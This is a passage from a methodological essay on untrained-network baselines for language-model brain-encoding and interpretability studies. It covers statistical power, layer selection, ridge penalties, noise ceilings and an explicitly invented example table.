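It helps to write down the claim first, because it determines the baseline. Testing whether training on text improves predictions requires a fully random network. If the claim is that the model's use of context improves predictions, a baseline with learned word vectors is also needed, since better word vectors alone could produce the improvement.

A paper should state the initialisation rule in full, including the normalisation weights and any parts that keep their trained values. Hosseini and colleagues saw an untrained GPT-2's score fall from well above chance to about zero when they changed the rule. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* is a good example of what to report. It describes two rules much like those Hosseini and colleagues compared, except that the researchers vary the standard deviation. It also explains how they set the random seed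 for each layer, so others can recreate the networks.

Draw enough random networks for a statistical test. On two benchmarks, all five of Parra's English-trained networks outscored all three random ones, but there are only 56 ways to divide eight scores into groups of five and three. In a rank test, even this perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of only

$$\frac{2}{\binom{8}{3}} = \frac{2}{56} = 0.036 .$$

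With twelve tests, the smallest p-value has to be below $0.05/12 = 0.0042$ under the correction Parra used. With seven random networks, the lowest attainable p-value would have been $2/\binom{12}{5} = 0.0025$, which is below that threshold.

Most studies use one public trained model, which has to beat at least 19 random copies for a one-sided p-value of 0.05. This test covers only the variation between random draws. A difference could be consistent across 100 draws and still come mostly from one participant, especially in Fedorenko2016, where one patient has almost half the electrodes, so the report should also show the difference for each participant.

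Researchers should set the rule for choosing layers before looking at the test scores. Parra averaged over all twelve layers, which avoids choosing a layer but includes some that predict poorly. For one English-trained network, the best layer reached about 0.15, while the average across layers and networks was about 0.12. Tuckute and colleagues instead used half of the sounds to choose a stage and the other half to score it. Whichever rule researchers use, they should apply it separately to the trained and untrained networks. An untrained GPT2-XL often does best at its input layer, so testing it at the trained network's best layer would make the baseline too weak.

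The trained and untrained networks should have the same pooling, context and contiguous splits, because a mismatch in any of these could be mistaken for an effect of training.

The ridge penalty needs more care, because the same value isn't always fair to both networks. If an untrained network's activations are ten times smaller than the trained network's, a penalty of 1 on the untrained network is as strong as a penalty of 100 on the trained one. Parra's analysis tried seven penalties from 0.001 to 1,000 without standardising the features. It would be safer to standardise the features using only the training data, choose the penalty separately for each network, and widen the range if the best value is at either end.

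The regressions for the trained and untrained networks should both include simple stimulus properties. Otherwise, the trained network could score higher just because it encodes sentence length more clearly than the untrained one. These properties should have their own penalty, as in banded ridge regression.

Finally, papers should report raw scores and noise ceilings for each dataset, and joint regressions on the trained and untrained features, which show the overlap that subtraction hides. The ceiling has to summarise the voxels the same way the score does. Brain-Score, a public library of benchmarks, takes the median over voxels, while Parra took the mean and so didn't divide by the library's ceilings. The mean and median scores differed by 0.005 to 0.010 for some networks, up to about a sixth of the English networks' advantage over random ones on the 243 sentences.

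Averaging over datasets can be equally misleading. Parra's four increments over random weights average about 0.03, which doesn't describe any of the benchmarks well.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a researcher might report a comparison on two datasets, one of short written passages and one of spoken stories. The scores are held-out $R^2$ values from contiguous splits. For regressions that include a random network, the scores are averaged over 20 such networks. All regressions except those marked "alone" also include position and word rate.

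| Invented results | Passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network alone | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Trained network alone | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| Position and word rate only | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Two untrained networks | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| One untrained and one trained network | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| Two untrained networks and static word embeddings | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| One untrained network, one trained network and static word embeddings | 0.051 | 0.021 |
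| Gain from training (95% interval) | 0.026 (0.018 to 0.034) | 0.002 (−0.005 to 0.009) |
| Gain from training beyond static embeddings (95% interval) | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.006 to 0.008) |
| Noise ceiling | 0.100 | 0.040 |

Each gain is the improvement from replacing one of the two untrained networks in a regression with a trained one, so the number of features stays the same.

These results would support this conclusion: "For the passages, training gave this architecture information about brain responses that position, word rate and random features did not provide. Some of that information was also absent from the static embeddings we tested. For the stories, we detected no gain."

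Training may still make a difference for stories, because the interval extends to 0.009, over a fifth of the ceiling. The extra information might come from the trained network having better word vectors than the static embeddings, rather than from syntax or context.

### What current software provides

Brain-Score fixes the choices in each analysis, from the amount of context to the layer used to predict the brain data, so researchers can run an untrained copy of a model under the same conditions as the original. Parra, for example, used the library to score random networks. But a fixed layer puts the untrained copy at a disadvantage if researchers chose that layer for the trained model.

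Researchers should also report the version of the library. Parra did so and listed where the loaded data differ from those in the original studies. For the 384 sentences, the library includes data from nine participants, although the original experiment had eight. For Blank2014, it includes data from five of the original ten.

Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, describe a library that leaves these choices to the user. It includes several baselines, such as word rate, static embeddings and a set of features that depend only on time. The time features give two moments $i$ and $j$ a similarity of

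$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|i-j|}{\ell}\right) ,$$

where $\ell$ controls how quickly it fades. The library can also make contiguous splits and remove data near the boundary between training and test sets. On two collections of recordings from people listening to stories, shuffled splits gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and trimming the boundaries lowered the scores further.

Binhuraib and colleagues do not list untrained networks among the available features, although a user could add them with a small extension. This baseline would benefit one of their demonstrations, which found that larger Pythia models, across a range of 14 million to 1 billion parameters, better predict brain responses during story listening. Pythia's developers have published the starting weights, so running the same analysis on them could show how much of the improvement appears in wider random networks.

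### What recent papers ask for

Heap and colleagues call for routine randomised baselines in interpretability research. Parra recommends reporting brain scores as increments over a matched random network, separating the results by benchmark, and adding a measure that doesn't need a fitted regression. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) recommends reporting six results separately: the held-out prediction score, the gain over simple stimulus properties, the advantage over matched controls, the size of the effect relative to the reliability of the recordings, how responses are organised across the brain, and whether a result depends on a particular computation.

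Some studies already include the main control, an untrained model. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared Qwen 3.5 models with fMRI recordings of people learning video games, and also tested random versions of three of the models. The trained models' encoding accuracy was 6.4 to 6.9 times higher. A ratio this large is good evidence that training matters, but studies should report the raw scores with it. Correlations of 0.065 and 0.010 have the same ratio as 0.65 and 0.10, but a little noise could greatly change the ratio of the first pair.

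*Topoformer* (2025) used both an untrained network and a control brain region. The trained model, a version of BERT with spatially organised units, aligned more strongly with the language network than with motor-related regions. The untrained version's alignment with the language network varied widely between participants and wasn't significant. The control region tests whether the match is specific to language areas, which an untrained network can't do. Researchers should still test the difference between trained and untrained scores directly, since one significant result and one nonsignificant result don't establish a difference.

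*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the analysis tool instead of the language model. It kept parts of the autoencoders at random values, tried two ways of drawing those values, and used the better one for each baseline in its main experiments. Fully trained autoencoders reconstructed activations significantly better than these baselines in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for tests that edited the model's behaviour. With three seeds per condition, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

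*Back to the Feature* objects to reporting a single brain score because it doesn't show which parts of a model produce the match. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features that predict different brain regions and moments. This could reveal more than an overall score, but it still needs an untrained control because sparse autoencoders also find features with good explanations in random networks.

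The most demanding proposal comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia requires a model to beat both the simple properties and the best of several stricter controls:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{model}} - \max\!\left(s_{\text{simple}},\ \max_{c} s_c\right) > 0 ,$$

where each $s$ is a held-out score and $c$ runs over the controls. They include random features of the same width, random features with the same autocorrelation, and text with shuffled tokens. None of 414 comparisons passed. The model beat the simple properties in 196 of them, but always lost to at least one of the stricter controls.

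This result is weaker evidence about language models than it appears. The model's predictions correlated positively with the brain responses in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so most of these regressions weren't working. Comparing the model with the best of many controls also makes the test harder to pass through chance alone. If eight controls are equally good and their scores have independent errors of the same size, the best score will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above their true score, so a model with a small real advantage would often fail the test. It would be fairer to choose the best control on separate data and then compare the model with it.

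### The case against one compulsory baseline

If journals required a fully random network in every study, some of the comparisons would be misleading. Acs and colleagues warn that random models may pick up only low-level patterns such as word identity. But they can do this very well, and Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs did it better than trained networks. A random network could therefore match a trained one on a task that mostly depends on recognising words, even if the trained one contains much more useful information about grammar.

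*SAEBench* (2025) compared the trained Pythia-1B with the same model at its starting weights. Probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Training therefore cut the error rate by more than half, from 16% to 6%, though the ten-point gap in accuracy looks modest. Autoencoders from the random model scored higher on another test, which measures how selectively one can disable a single concept. This may be because features tied to single words are easier to separate than abstract ones. If a trained model had to beat a random one on every measure, this result would count as a failure.

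A random network can also be too weak a control. Ahmed and colleagues tested speech networks that receive either a raw sound wave or a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Training improved brain predictions much more for the networks that receive the raw wave. These networks presumably learn something like a spectrogram, which random weights can't produce, so their larger improvement doesn't mean that they learned more about speech. A regression on the spectrogram would be a better baseline for that claim.

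Strict controls can also remove genuine effects, as Jia acknowledges. If the rising activity in Fedorenko2016 reflects the construction of meaning, adding word position to both regressions removes some of the response that a good model of language should explain. Researchers should therefore report scores both with and without controls for simple properties.

These are convincing objections to a single compulsory baseline, but they don't justify leaving baselines out. Journals could require authors to name the learned content their claim depends on and to include a baseline that lacks only that content. For a claim that training improves brain predictions, the baseline would usually be a copy of the network with all its weights randomized. For a claim about context, it would include trained word vectors, and for a claim about speech, it might be a spectrogram.
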